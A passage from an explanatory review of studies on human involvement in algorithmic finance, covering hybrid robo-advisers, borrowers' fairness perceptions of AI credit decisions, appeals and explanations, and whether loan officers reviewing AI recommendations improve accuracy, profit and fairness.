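The experiments lasted minutes or hours, but pensions and savings plans last for decades, and an investor who follows good advice today may abandon it in the next crash. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied what human advisers contribute over a longer period, using data on clients of a large American hybrid robo-adviser from 2014 to 2018. The clients were 64 years old on average, and the median client had about $479,000 invested.

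At this firm, an algorithm chose and managed the portfolio. A human adviser explained the plan, helped with matters such as tax and debt, and stayed in touch. The adviser wasn't strictly a human in the loop, because she didn't approve the algorithm's trades. The firm assigned new clients based on how busy each adviser was, so the match was close to random. The researchers could therefore compare advisers who usually kept their clients with advisers who lost them more often. To avoid circular reasoning, they left each client out of the adviser's record when studying that client.

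Clients of the high-retention advisers were less likely to leave, and the difference was greatest when returns were poor. The adviser had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns, as one would expect if the algorithm did the investing. Better investments therefore do not explain the higher retention.

Meeting records suggest that high-retention advisers kept more clients by meeting them more often in normal times. The other advisers became more active only after losses, when it was too late to change many clients' minds. Clients who left a low-retention adviser more often said that they disagreed with the robo-adviser's methods or wanted to manage their own money, while those who left a high-retention adviser more often mentioned the cost.

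The researchers then built a mathematical model of a client who learns about the service from its returns and decides in each period whether to stay. They estimate that a high-retention adviser gives a new client as much confidence in the service as about 20 years of performance data would, compared with about 12 years for a low-retention adviser. The high-retention adviser also makes the service more pleasant to use, a benefit worth 0.3% of the portfolio a year, and this matters more than the added confidence. Counting both benefits, a client with a low-retention adviser would need a payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth ($48,000 on $500,000) to be as well off as with a high-retention one.

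Walther's earlier presentation of the project in *Algorithm Aversion* divided people's resistance to automation into three parts: ongoing discomfort with an algorithm, pessimism about its ability, and uncertainty about its performance. Human contact could reduce all three, but discomfort was the most important. This fits the comfort explanation of the German results better than the idea that people expect a human to correct the algorithm's mistakes, since these advisers couldn't correct them.

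The $48,000 estimate depends heavily on the model, which infers how much clients value an adviser from how long they stay. An adviser who talked people into staying with a bad service would look valuable too. Staying was probably reasonable here, because the service's clients had higher and less varied returns than people who managed their own money, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Greig works for Vanguard, which sells hybrid advice.

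Every client in the study had access to a human adviser, so the study compares better advisers with worse ones and does not measure the effect of having an adviser at all. If the better advisers succeed because they meet clients regularly before anything goes wrong, a banker who approves an AI's recommendations in a back office would have very little of the same effect, however carefully she checks them.

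## Whether borrowers find credit decisions fairer when a person reviews them

Borrowers can't ignore a refusal, so researchers usually ask how fair a credit decision seems rather than whether people follow it. Fairness has several parts, including procedural fairness, which concerns how the bank reached its decision, and informational fairness, which concerns how well it explained the decision. A borrower might think the bank explained a refusal well but used a bad process to reach it.

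### A refusal with and without a human check

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They analysed answers from 267 people recruited online, and had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. Everyone read about Kim, who applied for a loan on a bank's website and was refused by email a few hours later.

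The researchers randomly varied four parts of the story:

- **Stakes:** Kim wanted to buy a house or go on holiday.
- **Explanation:** The bank either listed the information it had asked for, such as income and credit score, or also gave the weight of each item and the changes that would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** The AI either decided alone, or a bank employee checked its decision whenever its confidence was low.
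- **Right to contest:** Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide afresh using the original information.

Explanations greatly increased perceived informational fairness, and a right to contest the decision greatly increased perceived procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived procedural fairness, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. To check whether they had missed an effect, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 7.4 times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one. This is moderate evidence that oversight had no effect, but a study of this size could still have missed a small effect.

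The procedural fairness score averaged the answers to seven questions, including whether Kim had a voice, whether the process was consistent and whether it was free of bias. When Yurrita and colleagues analysed each question separately, they found that oversight slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and freedom from bias. They hadn't planned these comparisons and made many of them, so the declines may be due to chance. But 39 participants wrote that algorithms help to remove human bias, and someone who believes that could well think a decision is less fair when a bank employee reviews it.

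Part of the benefit of a right to contest came from the questions themselves. One of the seven asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and people naturally rated this low when the bank allowed no appeal. Those participants also read that the bank had ruled out appeals because of time constraints, which may have annoyed them more than reading nothing about appeals.

The right to contest also made people feel that Kim had more of a say, though still not enough. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −1.8 without an appeal, −0.8 when Kim could send new information, and −0.7 when a new person would decide. The two kinds of appeal received similar ratings for overall procedural fairness, although in an unplanned comparison people considered the new human reviewer more ethical.

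Human oversight may have failed to make decisions seem fairer because the employee saw only the cases where the AI was unsure, so participants may have assumed that nobody had read Kim's application. German banks use a similar process when they send yellow-light applications to an analyst. Whether or not the bank had human oversight, many participants wanted more human involvement than it offered, and 13 wrote that a human should always make the final decision.

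But the employee's limited role can't easily be the whole explanation. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wang and co-authors in which a person supervised every decision, and the process still didn't seem fairer. They suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. If the AI decides first, people may still see the decision-maker as not human, even when an employee checks the decision later.

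### When a person makes the final decision

Two years later, a study with some of the same researchers found that a human made a large difference. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI assessed a reported property, and the city sent the owner a warning letter if the AI judged the rental illegal. In the other, the AI only flagged the property, and a civil servant used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter.

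Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people it judges) and integrity. The civil servant and AI together scored higher than the AI alone on all three, though the researchers had predicted this only for ability and benevolence. Average benevolence rose from −1.7 to −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, which is still below the midpoint. Participants also considered the process fairer when the civil servant was involved, by an estimated 1.25 points on a seven-point scale.

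Perceived ability and integrity statistically accounted for the difference in fairness. Benevolence didn't predict fairness once the researchers controlled for the other two. If this holds for borrowers, a bank would gain more from a reviewer who seems competent and principled than from one who seems caring. That would differ from investment advice, where comfort appears to explain at least some of the banker's influence. The evidence is only correlational, though, and people may have rated the decision-maker more highly because they already thought the process was fair.

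The loan and rental studies may differ because the human had a different role in each, which is the explanation Yurrita and colleagues favour. The civil servant decided whether to send the letter, with advice from the AI, while Kim's bank let the AI decide and used its employee as a safety check. People probably see a civil servant with the final say as better able to do something about a mistake.

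The researchers also point out that they asked different questions in the two studies. In the rental study, they asked directly about the decision-maker, and in the loan study, they asked mostly about the process. Adding a person could make a decision-maker seem more adaptable without making the process seem any more consistent. They did ask one question about overall fairness in the loan study, but they used the answers to see how the different kinds of fairness were related, not to compare people who read about oversight with people who didn't.

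The setting could also matter. A property owner can't switch to another city government the way Kim can try another bank. A warning letter also accuses someone of breaking the rules, which a loan refusal usually doesn't, and people may particularly want a human to take responsibility for an accusation.

These explanations are hard to separate because the two studies differ in the human's role, the questions and the setting. Researchers could test the human's role by giving everyone the same loan refusal and questions. One group would read that software decided alone, another that an employee checked uncertain cases, and a third that an employee decided every case after seeing the software's recommendation. For now, the loan study is the better guide for a bank that sends only doubtful applications to its staff. The rental study offers some reason for optimism to a bank whose staff decide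 every application, but it isn't evidence about lending.

### What people dislike about algorithmic lending

Borrowers seem to prefer humans to an algorithm alone. In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that customers generally preferred decisions by human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. But people accepted an algorithm more readily if they understood how it reached its decisions, and friendly, interactive design also helped somewhat.

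Even if customers prefer loan officers to algorithms, Kim's case suggests that they may not think much better of a mostly automated bank for keeping a human involved. A bank therefore can't infer from that preference alone whether it should add an employee to an automated process.

The preference for humans also seems fairly weak. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch surveyed 3,971 Americans, each of whom imagined facing one of four decisions: a bank loan, a traffic fine, a place in a clinical trial or a coffee shop gift card. They randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, described how the two compared, and let people switch. When the two were equally fast and cheap and their error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human.

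Many people changed their minds when the algorithm was faster, cheaper or more accurate, and cost mattered more to them than accuracy. In the loan scenario, a cheaper algorithm meant a better interest rate, but only if it approved the application, so borrowers had to weigh the saving against their chance of getting the loan. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey had given them. A bank that automates decisions by default may therefore meet less resistance than the 65% suggests.

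The choices were hypothetical, so nobody faced a real refusal from the cheaper algorithm. The 65% figure also covers all four scenarios, and people preferred humans slightly more when the stakes were higher. Even so, the results fit the Consumer Reports survey, in which many people wanted human involvement but also cared about lower costs.

Some of the hostility to algorithmic lending may be a reaction to the data used rather than to the algorithm. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) describes an experiment for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Two participants played bankers who chose between two banks. Bank A used ordinary financial information, such as salary and debts. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information. A banker earned £5 for choosing Bank A and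 £6.50 for choosing Bank B.

The researchers then showed the two bankers' choices to a third person, who could punish a banker whose choice seemed unfair by moving money from that banker to the other. This spectator had no money at stake. One in five pairs of bankers actually received the money. A total of 1,828 spectators took part in August and September 2019.

Spectators who read a neutral description of Bank B moved an average of 28p from its banker to Bank A's. Others also read that Bank B's data might lead it to offer people different amounts of credit depending on their gender, ethnicity or social media use. This raised the average transfer by 35p to 45p, depending on which characteristic the description mentioned.

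The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that people view algorithmic lending negatively even when they read the neutral description. It cites the roughly 17% of those spectators who moved more than the 75p needed to equalise the bankers' earnings. But 28.5% moved money the other way, towards the banker who had chosen the algorithm, and many of the others may just have wanted to reduce the gap in pay. The experiment is much better evidence that people object to data that could lead to unequal treatment than that they object to algorithmic lending itself.

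Spectators who believed that Bank B's methods were more accurate punished its banker less. The researchers also asked everyone whether they would change their decision if Bank B were more accurate. Among those who had read the neutral description, the average transfer to Bank A's banker disappeared. But people who had read about gender or ethnicity and had previously doubted Bank B's accuracy hardly changed their decisions, so some people evidently don't think accuracy excuses unequal treatment.

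The experiment didn't include a human reviewer, and adding one may not have satisfied the spectators. A loan officer who reads one application at a time can't see whether the bank offers women less credit than men. The bank may not know either. CDEI's *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020) explains that banks avoid collecting sensitive information about customers because the law forbids them to treat people worse on that basis. Without the information, they can't test whether their algorithms discriminate indirectly.

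### Review before a decision or on appeal

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine applying for a loan and to choose between human review before the bank's decision and human review on appeal. In a study of 295 people, participants preferred review before the decision. The researchers attribute this preference to algorithm aversion, since with an appeal the algorithm decides first.

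They then tried to change people's minds in a study of 974 other participants. Some read a reminder that a reviewer could turn a refusal into an approval or an approval into a refusal. They report that this kind of reminder can make people favour review on appeal. Its effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made the initial decision, and this interaction explained only about 2% of the variation in answers.

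Nobody appeals against an approval, so having a person review only appeals can lead to more loans than having her review every file. Suppose software would approve 700 of 1,000 applicants. A reviewer who saw every file would reverse 14 of the approvals and 30 of the refusals, leaving 716 people with loans. If she handled only appeals and everyone the software refused appealed, the 700 approvals would stand and she would add 30 more, for a total of 730.

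But if only one in five appealed, and the reviewer reversed the same share of their refusals, she would help six people instead of 30. The total would be 706, ten fewer than with review beforehand. In this example, review on appeal gets more people a loan only if more than about 53% of those refused appeal. Appeals also favor people with the time and confidence to object. More loans aren't always better for borrowers, since some of the 14 people whose approvals the reviewer would have reversed might have been unable to repay.

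Banks have their own reasons to prefer appeals. Reviewing fewer cases costs less, and Xia and colleagues argue that human review beforehand can make decisions less accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* also found lower accuracy when people could adjust an algorithm's recommendations. In *How AI Can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly for involving humans only on appeal, using examples mainly from medicine. They say a reviewer can apply moral or legal reasoning and consider facts that are hard to quantify, while the algorithm still handles most cases efficiently.

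Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues, however, that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. If that is true of loan appeals, the right to appeal could make lending decisions less accurate even though it makes them seem fairer.

Timing may explain why people preferred earlier review in Xia and colleagues' study, while in Kim's case the right to contest improved perceived fairness and an employee's check beforehand didn't. Xia and colleagues asked people to compare earlier review with an appeal before they knew the outcome, whereas Kim's case had already ended in a refusal. Someone may well want a banker to read her application when she submits it, then care much more about an appeal once the bank has turned her down.

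### Feeling informed and spotting errors

Borrowers can only make good use of an appeal if they notice a mistake. Yurrita and colleagues found that people regarded explanations as an important part of fairness, but an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that an explanation can make people feel better informed while making them worse at finding mistakes.

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, gave 8,860 British adults five hypothetical credit applications. For each one, participants imagined being the applicant and either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers.

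Two of the five decisions were right, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on debt collection accounts and didn't take into account an income of £180,000 and other favourable facts. In the last, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

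Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had considered, their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application. A third added sources and averages for those factors, and the fullest also gave the exact rule behind the decision.

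| | Available data | Factors considered | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
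| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw the exact rule were the most likely to think they had enough information and the least likely to judge the decisions correctly. Their lower accuracy came from the two refusals where the algorithm used accurate data badly. Almost everyone noticed when the data was wrong, whichever explanation they saw, because they could compare it with the applicant's profile.

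Belton and colleagues hypothesize that a detailed explanation led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule, when they should have asked whether the rule made sense. This is plausible. A borrower who reads that the bank rejects anyone with several recent debt collection accounts may count hers, find that the rule applies to her and give up.

Every participant in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show that borrowers would do better with none. The researchers used a simplified model of who would miss a payment to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender could have other reasons to refuse someone with a high income. Real borrowers know much more about their own finances than participants knew about an invented applicant, so they may be better at noticing what the bank has left out.

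The experiment didn't compare decisions with and without human review, but a separate question tested whether participants understood how the credit provider used the algorithm. The correct answer was that the provider used it to compare applicants with similar people and flag high-risk ones for manual review. Only 46% of participants who saw the simplest explanation chose this answer, compared with about 34% of those who saw the exact rule. Some who answered incorrectly may have misunderstood the comparison with similar people, not the manual review. Still, a bank can't assume that borrowers will notice a human reviewer just because it mentions one.

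### What this means for a right of appeal

The bank in Kim's study explained its refusal by giving the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. This made the process seem fairer in the information it gave. But in Belton and colleagues' experiment, explaining which factors mattered also made people less likely to challenge a badly designed algorithm. A bank that adopted such explanations might be rated fairer and receive fewer appeals against the decisions that most deserve one.

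The number of appeals is a poor measure of how well a lender treats borrowers. A low number could mean that the lender makes few mistakes, or that borrowers don't recognise mistakes they could contest under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Banks could make this easier by listing in the refusal letter the data they used, including facts that the algorithm ignored, and asking the applicant what is missing or misleading. The retiring couple at the German bank would see that its records showed no income for them, and could reply with the severance letter without needing to understand the rating system.

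The person who hears the appeal should also be free to question the rule. If she checks only whether the data are correct and the software followed its instructions, she will repeat the mistake that many of Belton and colleagues' participants seem to have made, and the couple will be refused again. She needs the authority to make an exception for them and a way to report the rule to whoever can change it, since other early retirees may have accepted the same refusal without appealing.

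A bank could test new letters on customers before sending them out, using old applications with known errors, and count how many people challenge the cases that contain errors. Asking customers whether the letter was clear and fair would be cheaper, but in the British experiment, a bank relying on those answers would have chosen the explanation that left people worst at spotting mistakes.

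## Whether human reviewers improve AI decisions

To know whether its reviewers improve decisions, a bank has to count both the mistakes they correct and the mistakes they introduce. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and a reviewer overrides it 100 times. In 40 cases she corrects a mistake, and in 60 she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. That adds 20 errors overall, so accuracy falls by two percentage points. In general, if she corrects f decisions and spoils s out of a total of n, accuracy changes by (f − s)/n. The 900 decisions she left alone don't affect this change, however carefully she read them.

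The better the software, the more selective she has to be. Say the software is right with probability a, and she overrides a share h of its wrong decisions and a share g of its right ones. She improves accuracy only if

h(1 − a) > g × a, or h/g > a/(1 − a).

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions. If the software is right 70% of the time, she fixes 180 decisions in every 1,000 and spoils 28, a net gain of 152. If it is right 95% of the time, she fixes 30 and spoils 38, a net loss of 8. A bank that buys better software but keeps the same reviewer could therefore find her making its decisions worse overall.

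Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though they are rarely equally serious. Suppose a bank loses €5,000 when a borrower defaults and earns €500 when one repays. If the reviewer's 40 fixes all stopped bad loans and her 60 mistakes all turned away good customers, she saved the bank €200,000 and cost it €30,000, even though accuracy fell. With these figures, the bank makes the most money by refusing anyone whose chance of default is above about 9% (one in eleven). Most people just above that line would have repaid, and the bank's accounts don't show how being refused harms them. Anyone who reports that reviewers improve decisions should therefore say which errors became rarer.

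Human review can also have a net effect close to zero. Yang and colleagues found this among German bankers, whose final say did not compromise the AI's advice. Green's objection to human oversight is strongest where the net effect is negative. Two field studies of lending found positive net effects, though not for every loan or every reviewer.

### Disagreeing at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang and colleagues describe a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. The editors who published the experiment in *Management Science* write in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* that the human and algorithm together did better than either alone in all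 four conditions.

The algorithm was already very accurate, and the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators helped most when they noticed that the algorithm's rating conflicted with the factors it highlighted. For example, it might rate an applicant as high-risk while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. Evaluators were more likely to override such recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did.

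Showing evaluators the rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. In the terms used above, it raised h relative to g. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who reasoned differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but the joint decisions were no better. A bank therefore can't get useful review just by hiring people who think differently from its software.

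According to Lu, evaluators reduced the number of creditworthy applicants who were wrongly refused without significantly increasing defaults among approved borrowers. This benefits applicants, but the bank may benefit less. In the example with a €500 profit and a €5,000 loss, one extra default cancels the profit from ten creditworthy customers who would otherwise have been refused, so even a statistically insignificant rise in defaults could matter.

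Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a more limited benefit from human review at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had extensive information but no explanation of the machine's decisions did not improve them, and neither did those who had only the explanation. When evaluators had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone, and the gap between men and women narrowed. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider a case and connect facts they had overlooked.

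Human review helped in every condition of one experiment but only one condition of the other, and the reason is unclear. Part of the reason may be that the default rate counts only people who received loans, so it misses any reduction in wrongful refusals. But both results suggest reviewers need to see the facts of the case as well as the algorithm's reasons. This fits Belton and colleagues' finding that people judged refusals better when they saw all the available data.

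### What 24 loan officers added

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang fully automated its lending decisions, then brought people back. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers the higher rates the AI might have set. Competition was also pushing it towards small businesses with less informative records.

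Under the new arrangement, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer can change any of the terms, makes the final decision and must write down the reasons for it.

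In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. The average profit was 13,153 yuan with the officers' decisions and 12,109 yuan with the AI's. The officers increased profit by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced it on about 43% of the loans. Their worst decisions also lost more than their best ones gained. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the officers' effect on profit ranged from a loss of 24% of the amount lent to a gain of 11%.

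These officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved. They also lent larger amounts than it recommended (161,846 yuan on average, compared with 126,947), for longer terms and at lower interest rates.

Nobody knows what would have happened if the company had followed the AI, so the comparison depends on assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Where the AI recommended a refusal, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate for the previous month. They tried other assumptions and reached similar conclusions about when officers helped. However, the average gain of 0.2% is small enough to be sensitive to such choices.

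Much of the gain also came from lending more. The officers' average loan was 27% larger than the AI recommended, but the average profit was only 9% higher. This is a real contribution if the company has spare money and too few borrowers, but less so if lending more to one business means lending less to another.

Profit is also a poor measure of whether borrowers benefited. China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. As a result, the company usually recovers at least the principal, so a loan that ruined its borrower could still count as a success. Privacy law also stops the company from keeping information about rejected applicants, so the study can't measure how many people the AI and the officers both wrongly refused.

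The study is more informative about when officers helped. The table shows how their contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
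| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.2 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
| Employee handling the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
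| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer approved the loan around a national holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.2 |

The features with positive effects are signs of soft information, or information that is hard to record as data. For example, one officer learned that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating his home, and that the work was now finished. The German couple's severance letter would have provided the same kind of information.

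Chen and colleagues treat loans to people who had also borrowed elsewhere as a sign of algorithm aversion, since officers should have known the AI was better at complicated cases. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But the measure doesn't show what officers thought of the AI, and they may have found these loans harder. An officer who asks to see a financial statement again may also be doing what her bank's lawyers would want.

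The effect of shared origins is easier to interpret because the company assigned applications to officers at random. On average, officers made less profitable decisions about applicants from their own area, probably because they were more lenient, even though they could have learned something useful about these applicants.

### When a person knows something the software doesn't

Soft information also seems to explain why lenders benefited from discretion in an earlier experiment. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score to decide how much credit to give business customers. They gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from the machine's recommendations. Chen and colleagues report that this freedom was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk, especially for private companies without social media accounts, about which a machine had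 less information.

Sparse data can make human judgement useful outside lending too. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes an experiment by Kesavan and co-authors at an American car-parts chain. Profits rose by an average of 4.92% when people could adjust the forecasts used by the stock-ordering algorithm. Their adjustments helped most with products that had high margins or a short sales history.

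People do much worse when all the relevant information is already in the data. Using records from a small business lender in China, Liu (2020) found that a machine learning model processed codified information, such as accounts, much better than loan officers, who had limited attention and overreacted to figures that stood out. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting.

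In *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk car loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. This contradicts the common idea that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. The experiment didn't test people reviewing the algorithm's work, so it provides little evidence on whether a reviewer would have helped. But it suggests that difficulty alone is a bad reason to send a case to a person. The algorithm may be suited to a complicated file if the data are complete, whereas an unexplained gap in a simple file may require a phone call.

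Reviewers often fail to make this distinction. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also summarises experiments by Balakrishnan and co-authors, who found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. A loan officer who always gives her own opinion 30% of the weight would give the severance letter too little influence and her hunch about an ordinary applicant too much. Telling people which inputs the algorithm had considered reduced the problem, since they could then see whether they knew anything it hadn't considered.

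### Overseers and discrimination

Lawmakers also expect human overseers to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether they do for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, which represented doing a job. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender.

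The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would behave. The "generic" one used applicants' gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one left out both characteristics. In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times, with the help of a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. Those with the generic AI read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

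The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

Without an AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men. This difference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

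Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because they overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred. The low rate of agreement supports this. But the generic AI still influenced the overseers enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

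The sums were small, and nobody's home or job was at stake. Real loan officers also know more than six characteristics of an applicant. But the professionals might not have been more willing to act on their own view of fairness in real life. The researchers interviewed 13 of them and learned that they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests first.

Participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* faced a similar conflict. Acting as loan officers, they used an AI's predictions to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, they were more likely to override its recommendation, even though the recommendation maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Lu recommends making an algorithm's reasoning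 visible to reviewers, and this result suggests that a bank should display it automatically rather than let reviewers choose whether to see it.

Reviewers can have biases that neither they nor the bank expect. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a microlending platform where evaluators favoured female applicants, partly because of beliefs about who would repay and partly out of preference. Repayment records could correct the beliefs, but the preference would need another remedy, such as hiding the applicant's gender from the reviewer.

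### Reviewers who stop looking

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can cause two kinds of error. People may follow incorrect advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a credit analyst who asks a language model to summarise a company's accounts might copy a wrong debt figure into her report, or never learn about a lawsuit that the summary left out. The missing lawsuit is harder to catch because nothing on her screen looks wrong.

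Most experiments on this problem come from outside finance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. A bank creates the same problem if an employee can accept the AI's recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. The Chinese lender avoided this by making officers explain every decision.

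Human review can become less effective as AI improves, because reviewers get bored. An interviewee in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* says that people stop paying attention when they check a model every day and find nothing wrong. If a model makes one mistake in 10,000 outputs and an employee checks 100 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 100 working days. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* modelled how AI quality affects human effort and tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 CVs. Better AI can reduce people's effort so much that the combined result is worse than with a weaker AI.

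However, experienced professionals don't always defer to algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 college applications, in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions barely affected the experts' decisions. This is reassuring evidence of their independence, but it doesn't show that they chose better applicants than the algorithm would have.

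In *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, a survey by the AI vendor Hebbia, 84% of firms that fully trusted AI said they still verified every output. About 43% of finance teams had AI filling in and updating financial models. These figures are self-reported, and Hebbia has an interest in making AI look safe to use. The Evidence-Based Investor describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school that measured how AI inflates people's confidence. If AI has the same effect on analysts, those who check least well may still be quite sure that they checked.

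A better test would be to give analysts AI-written summaries with a known number of planted errors and count how many they find. Until banks or researchers run this test with language models, the evidence that staff catch the models' mistakes will come mostly from the staff's own reports.

### What a reviewer needs

At the German banks HIIG studied, what reviewers can do depends heavily on their authority. A risk analyst who receives a yellow-light case can, for example, accept property as alternative collateral. Front-desk staff have much less power to change a decision, but they help applicants avoid mistakes on the form. This help may prevent more bad decisions than overrides would, though override rates don't measure it.

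HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable in lending. Its interviews show convincingly that staff rescue some applicants, but not how many others they wrongly refuse. HIIG also found that nobody had an overview of the whole process, and warns that staff who don't understand the system might accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Such staff can't easily tell whether an applicant's story adds anything to the data the software already has.

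A reviewer can protect her judgement by recording an opinion before she sees the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It takes longer, and it could backfire with people like the European professionals, who already gave the AI too little weight. But a bank that records the reviewer's first opinion, the AI's recommendation and the final decision can also work out whether the reviewer or the AI was right more often, and whether the reviewer changed her mind at the right times.

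A reviewer also needs time. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that when loan officers at a large credit union were busy, using soft information led to worse loans. The Chinese lender's officers also made less profitable decisions at peak hours. That lender could afford half-hour interviews because it earned an average of 13,153 yuan, or well over €1,000, per loan. A bank that earns €20 on a small overdraft can't afford them, so it would do better to reserve its reviewers for cases with a specific gap or contradiction.

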